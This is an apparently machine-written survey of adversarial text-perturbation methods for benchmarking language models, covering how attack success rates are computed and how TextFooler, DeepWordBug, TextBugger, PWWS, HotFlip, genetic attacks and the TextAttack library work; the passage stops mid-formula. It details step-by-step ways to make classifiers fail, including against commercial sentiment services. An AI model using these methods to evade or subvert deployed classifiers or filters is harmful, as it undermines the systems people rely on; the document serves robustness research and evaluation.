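# Generating adversarial text perturbations for language model benchmarks: tools, design choices and reproducibility

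## What a perturbation generator produces and how a benchmark scores it

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or texts with known correct answers, and a model's score is the share of items it gets right. A perturbation generator is a program that changes an item's wording, spelling or layout while trying to keep the correct answer the same. If a model's correct answer changes anyway, that answer depended at least partly on these surface features. Researchers have written such generators since about 2017, first to test small text classifiers and later to test large language models on the benchmarks used to rank them.

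The changed text is a perturbation. The model under test is the target model (many papers use "victim model"), and an attack is a procedure that searches for a perturbation on which the target model fails.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that assembles attacks from four parts: a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method. In one of the paper's examples, a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, rated the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. The TextFooler attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier rated the new phrase negative with 100% confidence, although it was no less favorable to the actor.

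### What counts as an adversarial example

The definition that most later work can be fitted to comes from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Let F be the target model, x an input that F answers correctly, and x′ the perturbation. The goal function G(F, x′) is true when the model has failed in the way the attacker wants. Each of the constraints C1, …, Cn is a yes-or-no check on the pair (x, x′). Then x′ is a valid adversarial example if and only if

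G(F, x′) is true, and Ci(x, x′) is true for every i from 1 to n.

An attack on a classifier usually aims to make it output any wrong label, F(x′) ≠ y, where y is the item's correct label. A targeted attack has a harder goal, F(x′) = t, where t is a specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Attacks on other kinds of model need other goals; an attack on a translation system, for example, might aim to change every word of the translation. The definition covers only changes to existing inputs, but TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out that "adversarial example" in its wider sense also includes texts written from scratch to fool a model.

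Constraints matter more for text than for images. An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels so slightly that nobody sees a difference, but two different texts are never indistinguishable, so someone has to decide which differences to allow. Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks one on grammar. Spelling "summer's" as "5umm3r's" and altering other words in the same way exceeds a limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar, but a reader may well suspect tampering. Few attackers need to satisfy all four constraints. A plagiarist evading a detector needs grammatical text, while people sharing an illegal PDF do not mind if readers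 notice the alterations.

A perturbation must leave a benchmark item's correct answer unchanged. Preserving the meaning usually ensures this, but not always. If the task is to say whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the right answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far small edits move the scores of current models, counts an edit as semantics-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing that a solver needs. This criterion is better for scoring, but no simple program can check either it or meaning, so generators rely on proxies that a program can measure.

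### Kinds of edit, and how a program compares meanings

Character-level edits change letters inside words. They include typing errors, digits that look like letters ("fo01ish" for "foolish") and the Cyrillic letter that looks identical to a Latin "a". These edits are meant to give the model an unfamiliar sequence of symbols while a reader still understands the word and barely notices the change. Word-level edits replace, insert or delete whole words. Most often they replace a word with a synonym. Sentence-level edits paraphrase a sentence, rearrange its syntax or add material that should make no difference. One sentence-level attack appends "and true is true" five times to a statement that the model has to judge true or false.

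For character-level edits a program can simply count the changes. Synonyms are harder, because "perfect" and "spotless" share almost no letters. The standard device is a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector, that is, a list of numbers, learned from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. A program then compares two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity,

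cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two suffice to see the sum: for (3, 4) and (4, 3) the products add up to 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

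Ordinary word embeddings place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words appear in similar sentences. An attack on a sentiment classifier that swaps one for the other is invalid, because it changes the sentiment of the text. Many word-swap attacks therefore draw their candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, which are vectors adjusted after training to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

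A sentence encoder represents a whole sentence as one vector, as an embedding does for a word. The cosine between the vectors of x and x′ estimates how much meaning the edit preserved. Attacks have mostly used the Universal Sentence Encoder. According to figures collected by Morris and colleagues, its scores had a correlation of 0.782 with human similarity ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs, compared with 0.865 for a version of BERT trained for the purpose. The estimate is therefore decent but far from exact. To turn it into a constraint, the attack's designer picks a threshold and rejects every edit whose cosine falls below it. Whether the remaining edits keep the meaning still has to be tested with people, who have often judged that they do not.

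### Searching for a failure, or applying the same edit to every model

A benchmark can use a generator in two ways. It can run a new attack against each target model, trying successive edits to an item until one produces a wrong answer. Or it can apply fixed perturbations, which are edits made by rule without looking at the model's answers, and give every model the same altered texts. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes a similar distinction between typing errors or faulty text recognition and edits that an attacker selects because they make the model more likely to fail.

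The two procedures estimate different quantities. The search space S(x) of an item x is the set of texts that the permitted edits can produce and the constraints allow. Worst-case accuracy is the share of items on which the model answers correctly for every text in S(x). Accuracy under ordinary noise is the share of correct answers when a rule or a random draw picks one altered text per item. A model could score 85% under ordinary noise and 10% in the worst case, because one wrong answer among thousands of texts is enough for an item to count as incorrect in the worst case.

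If the constraints preserve a text's meaning, every failure a search finds is real, but the search may miss others, so the measured accuracy can be higher than the model's worst-case accuracy. Morris and colleagues ran two search methods under identical constraints against the same BERT classifier of film reviews, and one broke 91.1% of the attacked items while the other broke 95.0%. Loose constraints produce the opposite error. If the attack can change the meaning, some of the counted failures are correct answers to a different question, and the model looks worse than it is. A published figure can contain both errors. A search also doesn't measure how often ordinary users would come across the texts it finds, and because it alters the texts differently for each model, two models under attack are tested on different texts.

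Fixed perturbations give every model the same test inputs, which makes comparison between models much cleaner. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation of this kind changed the relative ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. But the result depends on which edits the designer chose. In *Brittlebench*, the most harmful way of padding the prompt with stray characters lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, by 21.61% on average across six benchmarks, while the most harmful paraphrase did not lower it. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) suggests that the choice matters little, because different types of perturbation act largely as interchangeable sources of noise, but the *Brittlebench* figures are hard to reconcile with that as a general rule.

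A collection of fixed edits cannot certify that a model is safe against an edit outside the collection. Trying every edit on every item, and counting the item as lost if any edit breaks it, comes closer to measuring the worst case, but it exhaustively searches only a very small space. Some test sets use fixed texts that were found by searching for edits that break particular models. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran attacks against BERT and a related model, kept the perturbations that worked, and gave everybody the same frozen texts. They call this approximately worst-case, which is fair for the models they attacked but less certain for any other.

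A benchmark can report more than one measure. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) applied the same character- and word-level noise to four models under 32 conditions, with 200 items in each, and reported clean accuracy, mean accuracy under noise and the relative drop between them. It also ran a separate adversarial probe on 50 items.

### Success rates and what they divide by

Clean accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly in their original form. Attack success rate usually means the share of attacked items for which the attack finds a valid perturbation that makes the model fail. Accuracy after attack is the share of all items that the model still answers correctly after every successful perturbation is applied.

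Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the model gets 900 right, a clean accuracy of 90%. The attack leaves the other 100 alone, because the model already fails on them. It flips 720 of the 900, so 180 correct answers remain. From these few counts one can compute four different percentages, and papers have called the first three of them the success rate:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Flipped items ÷ items correct at the start | 720 / 900 = 80% |
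| Flipped items ÷ all items | 720 / 1,000 = 72% |
| Items wrong after the attack ÷ all items | 820 / 1,000 = 82% |
| Items still correct after the attack ÷ all items (accuracy after attack) | 180 / 1,000 = 18% |

TextAttack reports the 80% figure, and *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses the same denominator. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts accuracy after the attack from original accuracy and calls the difference the success rate, which gives 90 − 18 = 72 points. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides the number of adversarial examples produced by the number of samples selected, which also gives 72%. The formula in *LimeAttack* (2023) divides the number of items that are wrong after the attack by the size of the dataset. This gives 82%, because it counts the 100 items that the model never got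 right as successes, unless the experimenters removed them beforehand.

Citing an earlier definition does not settle which denominator to use. *LimeAttack* credits its formula to "Wang et al. 2021", apparently the *Adversarial GLUE* paper, whose wording it follows closely. But the formula printed in that paper has a different, faulty denominator. It divides item by item, by 1 if the model was initially right and by 0 if it was wrong, so a single initial mistake makes the whole sum undefined. Wang and colleagues presumably meant to divide the total number of flipped items by the total number of initially correct items, which again gives 80%. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) instead divides wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples. This gives 80% if the total includes all 900 attempts, but 100% for any attack if it includes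 only the successful ones.

When the denominator is the set of initially correct items, the measures fit together in one line:

accuracy after attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

In the example, 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The identity is useful for checking published results. TextAttack provides a log of DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, run on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 157 right before the attack, which flipped 128 of them, so the success rate is 128/157 = 81.5% and the accuracy after attack is 29/200 = 14.5%. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports 415 successes, 28 failures and 55 skipped items for one run of the attack TextBugger, or 498 items in total. These counts give a clean accuracy of 443/498 = 88.96%, a success rate of 415/443 = 93.68% and an accuracy after attack of 28/498 = 5.62%, which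 match the paper's reported figures.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the success rate, which is exact only if the model classified every item correctly before the attack. With a clean accuracy of 90% and a success rate of 80%, this formula gives 20% instead of the true 18%, and the gap widens as clean accuracy falls. Many experiments meet the condition by sampling only items that the model classifies correctly, typically 1,000 of them, but *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) warns that this may introduce selection bias.

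The choice of measure can also change which model looks more robust. A second, weaker model might get 600 of the 1,000 items right and lose 420 of them to the attack. Its attack success rate is 70%, so it looks more robust than the first model, at 80%, but both end with 180 correct answers. The success rate measures the share of a model's correct answers that the attack overturns, while accuracy after attack also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack, a dependence that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes for adversarial examples in general. Both measures also depend on the query budget, which is the number of times the attack may call the model for one item. A smaller budget leaves the model with a higher accuracy after attack. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* set no limit, and observed that text classification had no established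 protocol for such tests.

Results from fixed perturbations have to be recorded differently, because the edits are applied to every item, including those the model got wrong, and sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 edits for language-model benchmarks, describes one that swaps easily confused words. When a question was changed to "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", a model's answer changed from the correct "Wind" to "Snow". Over the test's 1,172 science questions, this edit lowered mean accuracy by 0.85 percentage points, a net loss of about ten correct answers, although around fifty answers changed on each model. If all fifty changed between right and wrong, roughly thirty became wrong and roughly twenty became right. Mean accuracy shows only the net change, so a benchmark built on fixed edits has to report the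 two counts separately. For a search-based attack, the minimum to report is the number of items, the number correct at the start and the number flipped, from which a reader can calculate any of the percentages above.

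## Separate attacks with separate code, 2017–2019

Between December 2017 and the summer of 2019, six research groups published attacks that later toolkits rebuilt: HotFlip, DeepWordBug, a genetic algorithm, TextBugger, PWWS and TextFooler. Each group wrote its own code, chose its own target models and set its own rules for acceptable edits. Only TextFooler targeted BERT, and most of the other target models were small classifiers, either convolutional networks, which scan short runs of words or letters, or LSTMs, which read a text in order and retain information from earlier parts.

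HotFlip is a white-box attack, which needs access to the target model's parameters. TextFooler, DeepWordBug, PWWS and the genetic algorithm are black-box attacks, which need only the score that the model gives each label for a submitted text. TextBugger has white-box and black-box versions.

### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wanted TextFooler to change as few words as possible, so it begins by finding the words on which the model's answer depends most. Let F_y(x) be the score that the target model gives the correct label y for the text x, and let x∖w be the text with the word w deleted. The importance of w is

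I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)

as long as the model still answers y after the deletion. If the deletion changes the answer to another label z, TextFooler adds the rise in that label's score:

I(w) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖w)] + [F_z(x∖w) − F_z(x)].

With only two labels, the rise in the new label's probability equals the drop in the original label's, so a word whose removal flips the prediction gets an importance score of twice the drop. TextFooler sorts the words by importance and then filters stop words such as "the" and "when" out of the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

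For the most important remaining word, TextFooler finds up to 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings whose cosine similarity to the word is above 0.7. It uses a part-of-speech tagger to discard neighbours from a different word class. It then substitutes each remaining neighbour into the sentence and drops those that make the sentence fall below a similarity threshold on the Universal Sentence Encoder. The target model scores the remaining sentences. If any of them change the model's prediction, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original text. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the correct label's score the most, if any does, and moves to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words without changing the prediction.

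Changing one word is enough to flip BERT's label for "Perfect performance by the actor", an example from Morris and colleagues. BERT rated the full phrase 99% positive. Suppose that the phrase scores 60% positive without "Perfect", 97% without "performance" and 98% without "actor". Their importances are then 0.39, 0.02 and 0.01, so TextFooler tries to replace "Perfect" first. It skips "by" and "the" because they are stop words. The neighbours of "Perfect" might include "flawless", "ideal", "spotless" and "perfection". The tagger rejects "perfection" because it is a noun. If the other three pass the sentence check, BERT scores the phrase with each of them in place. If only "Spotless" turns the label negative, TextFooler stops and returns "Spotless performance by the actor". If all three phrases stayed positive, it would keep the one with the lowest positive score, perhaps "Ideal performance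 by the actor", and then look for a substitute for "performance".

This toy run makes nine calls to the model: one for the original, five for the deletions and three for the candidates. Jin and colleagues counted 166 calls per review against BERT on MR, a set of single-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words.

The ranking makes TextFooler much more effective. On MR, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order. The sentence check makes the attack somewhat harder, as accuracy fell to 6.2% without it, but it also keeps out some poor substitutes. Without the check, "expressive" became "diction" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive".

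Anyone rebuilding TextFooler from the paper has to guess the threshold for this check, because Jin and colleagues don't give one. Their pseudocode also compares each candidate with the current, partly edited text, whereas their prose compares it with the original. With the pseudocode's comparison, a series of small edits can take a sentence far from the original even though each edit passes the check.

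### Misspelling the important words

More than a year earlier, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) had described DeepWordBug, which also ranks the words and changes them from the top down. It misspells words instead of replacing them, either by swapping two adjacent letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one at random. A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and treats every string outside it as the same "unknown" word, so changing "Team" to "Taem" or "Texm" hides the word from the model.

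Gao and colleagues tried four ways of scoring a word's importance. One replaces the word with the "unknown" marker and records the drop in the model's score. Two others compare the model's scores with and without the word, using only the text before it (temporal head) or after it (temporal tail). In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the temporal head score of "favorite" is F("This is definitely my favorite") − F("This is definitely my"), and its temporal tail score is F("favorite restaurant") − F("restaurant"), where F is the model's score. The fourth is a weighted sum of the head and tail scores. DeepWordBug then edits words in order of importance until it has made 30 character edits, counting a swap as two. It doesn't check along the way whether the model has already failed, so it can make 30 edits to a text when one would have been enough.

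Gao and colleagues reported that, averaged over eight datasets, accuracy fell by 68% in relative terms for a word-level LSTM and by 48% for a character-level convolutional network. Random typos within the same budget reduced the LSTM's accuracy by only 7%. The 68% and 48% figures are best-case results, because each comes from the scoring method that worked best on that model. The tail score, which produced the 68% figure, reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by only 32%.

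*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) chooses each replacement by its effect on the target model. It makes five variants of each important word and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most. For "awfully", the variants are "awfull y", "awfuly", "awfluly", "awfu1ly" and the near neighbour "terribly". The attack stops as soon as the model mislabels the text, and gives up if the text's similarity to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, falls to 0.8. The white-box version ranks words by the gradient of the correct label's score. The black-box version first submits each sentence separately, ignores those that the model labels differently from the whole text, and ranks the words in the rest by the effect of deleting each one.

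In the white-box setting, TextBugger made an LSTM misclassify 86.7% of the reviews it attacked from IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. In the black-box setting, it succeeded on 100% of IMDB reviews against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft. DeepWordBug reached 68.1% and 56.3% on the same services, but Li and colleagues had set it to alter 10% of the words in every text, and it has neither a synonym edit nor a similarity threshold. The difference therefore cannot be attributed to TextBugger's choice of misspellings alone. The comparison is also hard to repeat, because the companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the weaknesses in the next versions of their services.

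### WordNet synonyms weighted by saliency

Misspellings are easy to undo with a spell checker, as Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, pointed out. Their attack, PWWS, takes its substitutes from WordNet, a large hand-built database of English that groups words by meaning. For every word w_i it tries all the synonyms and keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most. Call that drop ΔP_i. It also computes the word's saliency S_i, which is the drop when the "unknown" marker takes the word's place. PWWS then replaces words in descending order of

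H_i = ΔP_i × e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

until the label changes. The fraction turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1.

The weighting is mild. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.4 and a ΔP of 0.10, and another has a saliency of 0 and a ΔP of 0.20. The first word's weight is larger by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5, which makes its ΔP equivalent to 0.15. PWWS still replaces the second word first. The order therefore depends mostly on the ΔP of each word's best synonym, and PWWS has to test every synonym of every word before it makes its first replacement.

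PWWS can also replace the name of a person, place or organisation with the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the correct label. The new name isn't a synonym, and choosing it requires the whole labelled dataset, which is why TextAttack's version of PWWS omits this step.

Ren and colleagues reported that PWWS cut the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM (one that reads the text in both directions) on IMDB from 84.86% to 2.00%, and that of a convolutional network from 86.55% to 5.50%. They report generating 2,000 adversarial examples with each method. Accuracy on 2,000 texts must be a multiple of 0.05%, but several of their printed accuracies, such as 56.72%, are not, so some figures probably rest on a different number of texts. They also give the average drop on IMDB as 81.05 points, which is the drop for the convolutional network alone; the average of the two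 is 81.96. These discrepancies do not alter the general result. The attack has stayed in use, and *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, from 2025, ran PWWS on its test samples.

### A population of altered texts

An attack that works down a ranking never undoes a swap. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) instead kept many altered versions of a text at once and combined the promising ones, imitating natural selection.

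The basic step of this genetic attack, called mutation, picks a word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours, and looks up at most eight neighbours within a set distance in counter-fitted embeddings. A language model ranks these candidates by how likely they are in context, and the attack keeps the best four. It then replaces the original word with the candidate that most raises the score of the wrong label the attacker wants.

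The attack applies this step 60 times to the original to make a population of 60 altered texts, and scores each by the probability the model gives the target label. If the best text already fools the model, the search stops. Otherwise, that text passes unchanged into the next generation, and the attack fills the other 59 places with children. For each child, it draws two parents, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be drawn, then copies the word at each position from one parent or the other at random, which is called crossover. For example, crossing "horrific acting, terrible plot" with "terrible acting, horrific plot" could produce "horrific acting, horrific plot", which has both swaps. Each child then receives one more mutation. The attack runs for at most 20 generations.

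Alzantot and colleagues claimed success on 97% of 1,000 IMDB reviews against an LSTM. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they claimed 70% of 500 items. They attacked only items that the models already classified correctly. Repeating the mutation step greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52% of the IMDB reviews. Both methods drew on the same edits, so this is decent evidence that the population helped, but it required a lot of computation. Testing four candidates for each of 60 texts can take 240 model calls per generation, and a successful attack on a review took 43.5 seconds on average. Researchers still build on the idea. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, a genetic attack that also picks its words at random.

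### Choosing edits by gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided most of these trial calls by using the model's own derivatives. HotFlip represents each character as a list of zeros with a single one that marks the letter. Let J be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Replacing letter a with letter b at some position changes the loss by approximately

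∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two letters at that position. One ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain derivatives, give this estimate for every letter at every position. A black-box attack would have to try each change separately. The estimate is only approximate, because a derivative describes tiny changes and a letter swap is not tiny.

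HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits. At each step, it keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts and extends each with further flips, up to a limit of 10% of the characters. It allows a flip only if the new string is not a known word, since turning one real word into another could change the meaning. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic of a report about Soweto from "World" (57%) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

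In an experiment on the full AG's News test set of 7,600 articles, HotFlip fooled a character-level network that sorts articles into four topics on 98.16% of items. For the word-level version, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the old one and the same part of speech, and they did not allow stop words to be replaced. With one or two swaps per text, they found only 41 adversarial examples against a convolutional sentiment classifier, or 2% of the items it had classified correctly. The model and the task had also changed, so the constraints cannot explain the whole difference, but a method that succeeds on 98% of items in one search space can evidently succeed on very few in another.

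### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

The table sets out the headline results as the papers reported them.

| Attack | Target model | Test data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Character-level network | AG's News, 7,600 items | 98.16% success |
| DeepWordBug | Word-level LSTM | Eight test sets of 6,744 to 650,000 items | 68% average relative loss of accuracy |
| Genetic attack | LSTM | IMDB, 1,000 initially correct | 97% success |
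| Genetic attack | Small feed-forward network | SNLI, 500 initially correct | 70% success |
| TextBugger, white-box | LSTM | IMDB, from a test set of 25,000 | 86.7% success |
| TextBugger, black-box | Amazon and Microsoft services | IMDB, from the same test set | 100% success |
| PWWS | Bidirectional LSTM | IMDB, 2,000 examples | Accuracy 84.86% → 2.00% |
| TextFooler | LSTM | IMDB, 1,000 items | Accuracy 89.8% → 0.3% |
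| TextFooler | BERT | MR, 1,000 items | Accuracy 86.0% → 11.5% |

Some differences in measurement are easy to remove. Dividing the accuracy lost by the starting accuracy gives success rates on IMDB of 97.6% for PWWS and 99.7% for TextFooler, assuming no edit turned a wrong answer into a right one. But the two attacks were still tested on different networks. The same calculation gives PWWS a success rate of only about 37% against a convolutional network on AG's News, some 60 points below its IMDB result. When results for one attack vary that much between experiments, a two-point difference is very weak evidence that TextFooler is the stronger attack.

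The attacks also used different sources of synonyms and different checks on them. PWWS took synonyms from WordNet and did not check whether they fit the context. The genetic attack took candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and filtered them with a language model, which removes 65% of the candidate words on average, as *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* reported in 2020. TextBugger took its word swaps from embeddings that were not counter-fitted. An attack with more candidates and fewer checks has more chances to find a failure, regardless of how good its search method is.

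Jin and colleagues ranked TextFooler above the genetic attack. On IMDB they reported a 99.7% success rate with 5.1% of the words changed, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. On SNLI the success rates were 95.8% and 70.0%. Their figures for the genetic attack are identical to those Alzantot and colleagues had published, so they apparently copied them instead of running the attack again. The target models differed, although Jin and colleagues describe the comparison as using the same target model and dataset. The IMDB targets were separate LSTMs with different designs. On SNLI, Alzantot and colleagues had attacked a simple network that adds up word vectors, while Jin and colleagues attacked InferSent, a more complex sentence-encoding model. The 86.7% listed for TextBugger in the same comparison is its white-box result against another LSTM.

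In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) objected that the comparison ignored the filters, because TextFooler screened its edits with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack with a language model. The rules differed in other ways too. Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 20% of the words on IMDB or 25% on SNLI. The SNLI sentences they altered average nine words, so the genetic attack could usually change at most two. TextFooler has no such cap, and it considers up to 50 neighbours per word, while the genetic attack starts from eight. Removing TextFooler's sentence check lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI only from 4.0% to 3.6%, so the check barely restrained the attack on these short texts. Much of TextFooler's lead on SNLI may therefore come from looser rules.

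Even the share of words changed is misleading, because the reviews differed in length. Alzantot and colleagues cut theirs to 100 words, so 14.7% is at most about 15 words. TextFooler was tested on reviews averaging 215 words, so 5.1% is about 11. It probably changed fewer words per review, but more than a third as many.

PWWS had a fairer test, because Ren and colleagues gave all their baselines the same WordNet synonyms. On IMDB, replacing words in reading order cut the bidirectional LSTM's accuracy to 3.57%, while PWWS cut it to 2.00%, so PWWS's word ordering gained less than two points on that model. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, it gained 9.5 points against an LSTM. The baselines were simple, however, and the test does not show how PWWS compares with the genetic attack.

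Morris and colleagues complain that missing source code and small details left out of publications made reimplementing other researchers' attacks slow and error-prone. When Yoo and colleagues gave TextFooler's deletion ranking and the genetic search the same candidates and filters, the genetic search usually made BERT misclassify more reviews, but it needed far more calls to the model.

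## How TextAttack builds an attack from four parts, 2020 onward

Morris and colleagues designed TextAttack so that researchers would no longer have to rewrite whole attacks. Published attacks shared many parts, so the library contains one copy of each part and defines a published attack as a recipe, a fixed combination of parts and their settings. The 2020 paper lists 16 recipes, and adding another often required only one or two new parts.

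In TextAttack, a transformation takes a text and returns every edit its rule can produce, good or bad. A constraint takes the current text and a list of edited versions, and returns yes or no for each. The goal function runs the target model on a text, returns a score and indicates whether the attack has succeeded. The search method uses these results to decide which edits to try next.

This division lets a researcher replace one part without changing the others. To use TextFooler against a translation system, a researcher only needs to swap in a goal function for translations, such as minimising BLEU, a measure of how much two translations overlap. With another goal function, input reduction, the aim is to delete as many words as possible while keeping the model's label the same, rather than to change the label as usual.

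A setting inside one part can change what the success rate measures. Under TextAttack's untargeted classification goal, an attack normally succeeds when the model no longer predicts the correct label. If the user sets an optional maximum score, the attack instead succeeds as soon as the correct label's score falls below that number, even if the prediction has not changed, so the success rate is not the share of flipped predictions.

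### One review in the loop

The example in TextAttack's attack code uses the review "I really enjoyed the new movie that came out last month", labelled positive. The attack ranks words by deleting them, takes up to 50 neighbours for each word from counter-fitted embeddings, and accepts a neighbour only if its cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.9.

The goal function first runs the target model on the unchanged review. If the model already labels it "negative", the attack records the item as skipped and stops. Otherwise the search method looks up which positions it may edit. "I", "the", "that" and "out" are stop words, so seven of the eleven words remain. The search deletes each of these in turn, and the goal function scores the seven shortened reviews.

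Suppose deleting "enjoyed" lowers the positive score the most. The transformation then returns up to 50 copies of the review, each with a different neighbour in place of "enjoyed". The attack checks them against the constraints in the order the recipe lists them. Each constraint receives only the texts that passed the one before, so a slow check such as a sentence encoder runs on fewer texts if it comes last, as it does in TextFooler. If six copies pass every constraint, the attack sorts them alphabetically to keep their order the same from run to run, and the target model scores them.

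The attack succeeds if the model labels one of the six negative. Otherwise the search moves to the next word in the ranking, as TextFooler does, and the attack fails if no words are left. Goals with no natural stopping point, such as input reduction, have a separate result called "maximized".

This run has made 14 calls to the model: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates. Jin and colleagues' procedure would have needed 18, because it also scores the deletion of stop words before discarding them from the ranking. According to TextAttack's *Releases*, version 0.3.7 made the greedy search use fewer queries when rules exclude some words. Version 0.2.15 had earlier fixed a bug that underreported the average number of queries. Query counts from different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

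The attack also caches the edits that a transformation returned for a text, whether each edit met the constraints, and the model's output for every text it has scored. By default, the first two caches hold up to 32,768 entries each, and the cache of model outputs holds about a million. The attack does not cache edits from random transformations, such as random misspellings, because a second call should be able to give a different result. Caching helps most when a search keeps returning to the same texts. According to Morris and colleagues, caching alone made the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues five times faster.

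### Keeping the original text, and keeping some words fixed

Many earlier implementations split a text into tokens, the units the model reads, and then discarded the original text. Editing the tokens could damage capitalization and word boundaries. In an example from Morris and colleagues, an attack replaced part of "aren't" and produced "aren'too".

TextAttack avoids this with an object called AttackedText, which stores the original string and a list of its words. AttackedText replaces a word directly in the string, leaving the surrounding punctuation and spacing unchanged. It also records which positions have changed, how positions in the original correspond to those in the current version, and which version came before. A researcher can go back through the versions to find the edit at which a text lost its meaning. When AttackedText deletes a word, it also removes the extra space, but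 its treatment of punctuation is undefined, according to a comment in the code.

Some benchmark items have more than one field. Entailment tests such as SNLI, for example, pair a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. AttackedText stores the fields under their names, joins them into one text for editing and separates them again for the model.

Pre-transformation constraints are rules that determine which positions the transformation may change before it proposes anything, which saves embedding lookups and model calls. The stop-word rule protects common function words, and the repeat rule prevents the attack from editing the same word twice. A column rule can protect a whole field, such as the premise. Other rules protect words below a minimum length or beyond a certain position in the text. TextAttack's current reference index also lists rules for specific positions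 and phrases, which a benchmark designer could use to protect a quantity or the answer options in a question.

The choice of stop words, which an attack leaves unchanged, can greatly affect whether an edit preserves meaning. TextAttack's augmenters edit text without querying a target model, and Morris and colleagues demonstrate one that uses the same embeddings on the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand". One of its outputs is "What I significant create, I do not understand", which is ungrammatical and has lost a negation. The TextFooler recipe takes its stop words from Jin and colleagues' released code, whose list includes "cannot", "not", "never" and "nothing", so it would leave "cannot" unchanged. The list protects "hundred" but not "two" or "thousand", so it isn't sufficient for arithmetic questions.

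### The TextFooler recipe, line by line

The recipe is a short piece of Python in TextAttack, with comments on where its settings come from. It starts with the transformation, which proposes up to 50 of a word's nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings as replacements. The next two rules prevent the attack from changing the same word twice or changing stop words. Another rule restricts edits in entailment items to the hypothesis.

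Next, the recipe requires each substitute to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the word it replaces. Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7, but TextAttack's developers used the value in the released code. The substitute must also have the same part of speech, except that nouns and verbs may replace each other. In another demonstration of the augmenter, "my cat offers" becomes "my cat offerings", a verb-to-noun swap of the kind this exception permits.

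The last constraint compares sentences with the Universal Sentence Encoder. It does not encode the whole text, only a window of 15 words: the word just changed and seven on either side. Near the beginning or end of the text, the window shifts inward so that it still contains 15 words. The recipe measures similarity by the angle θ between the two vectors,

angular similarity = 1 − θ/π,

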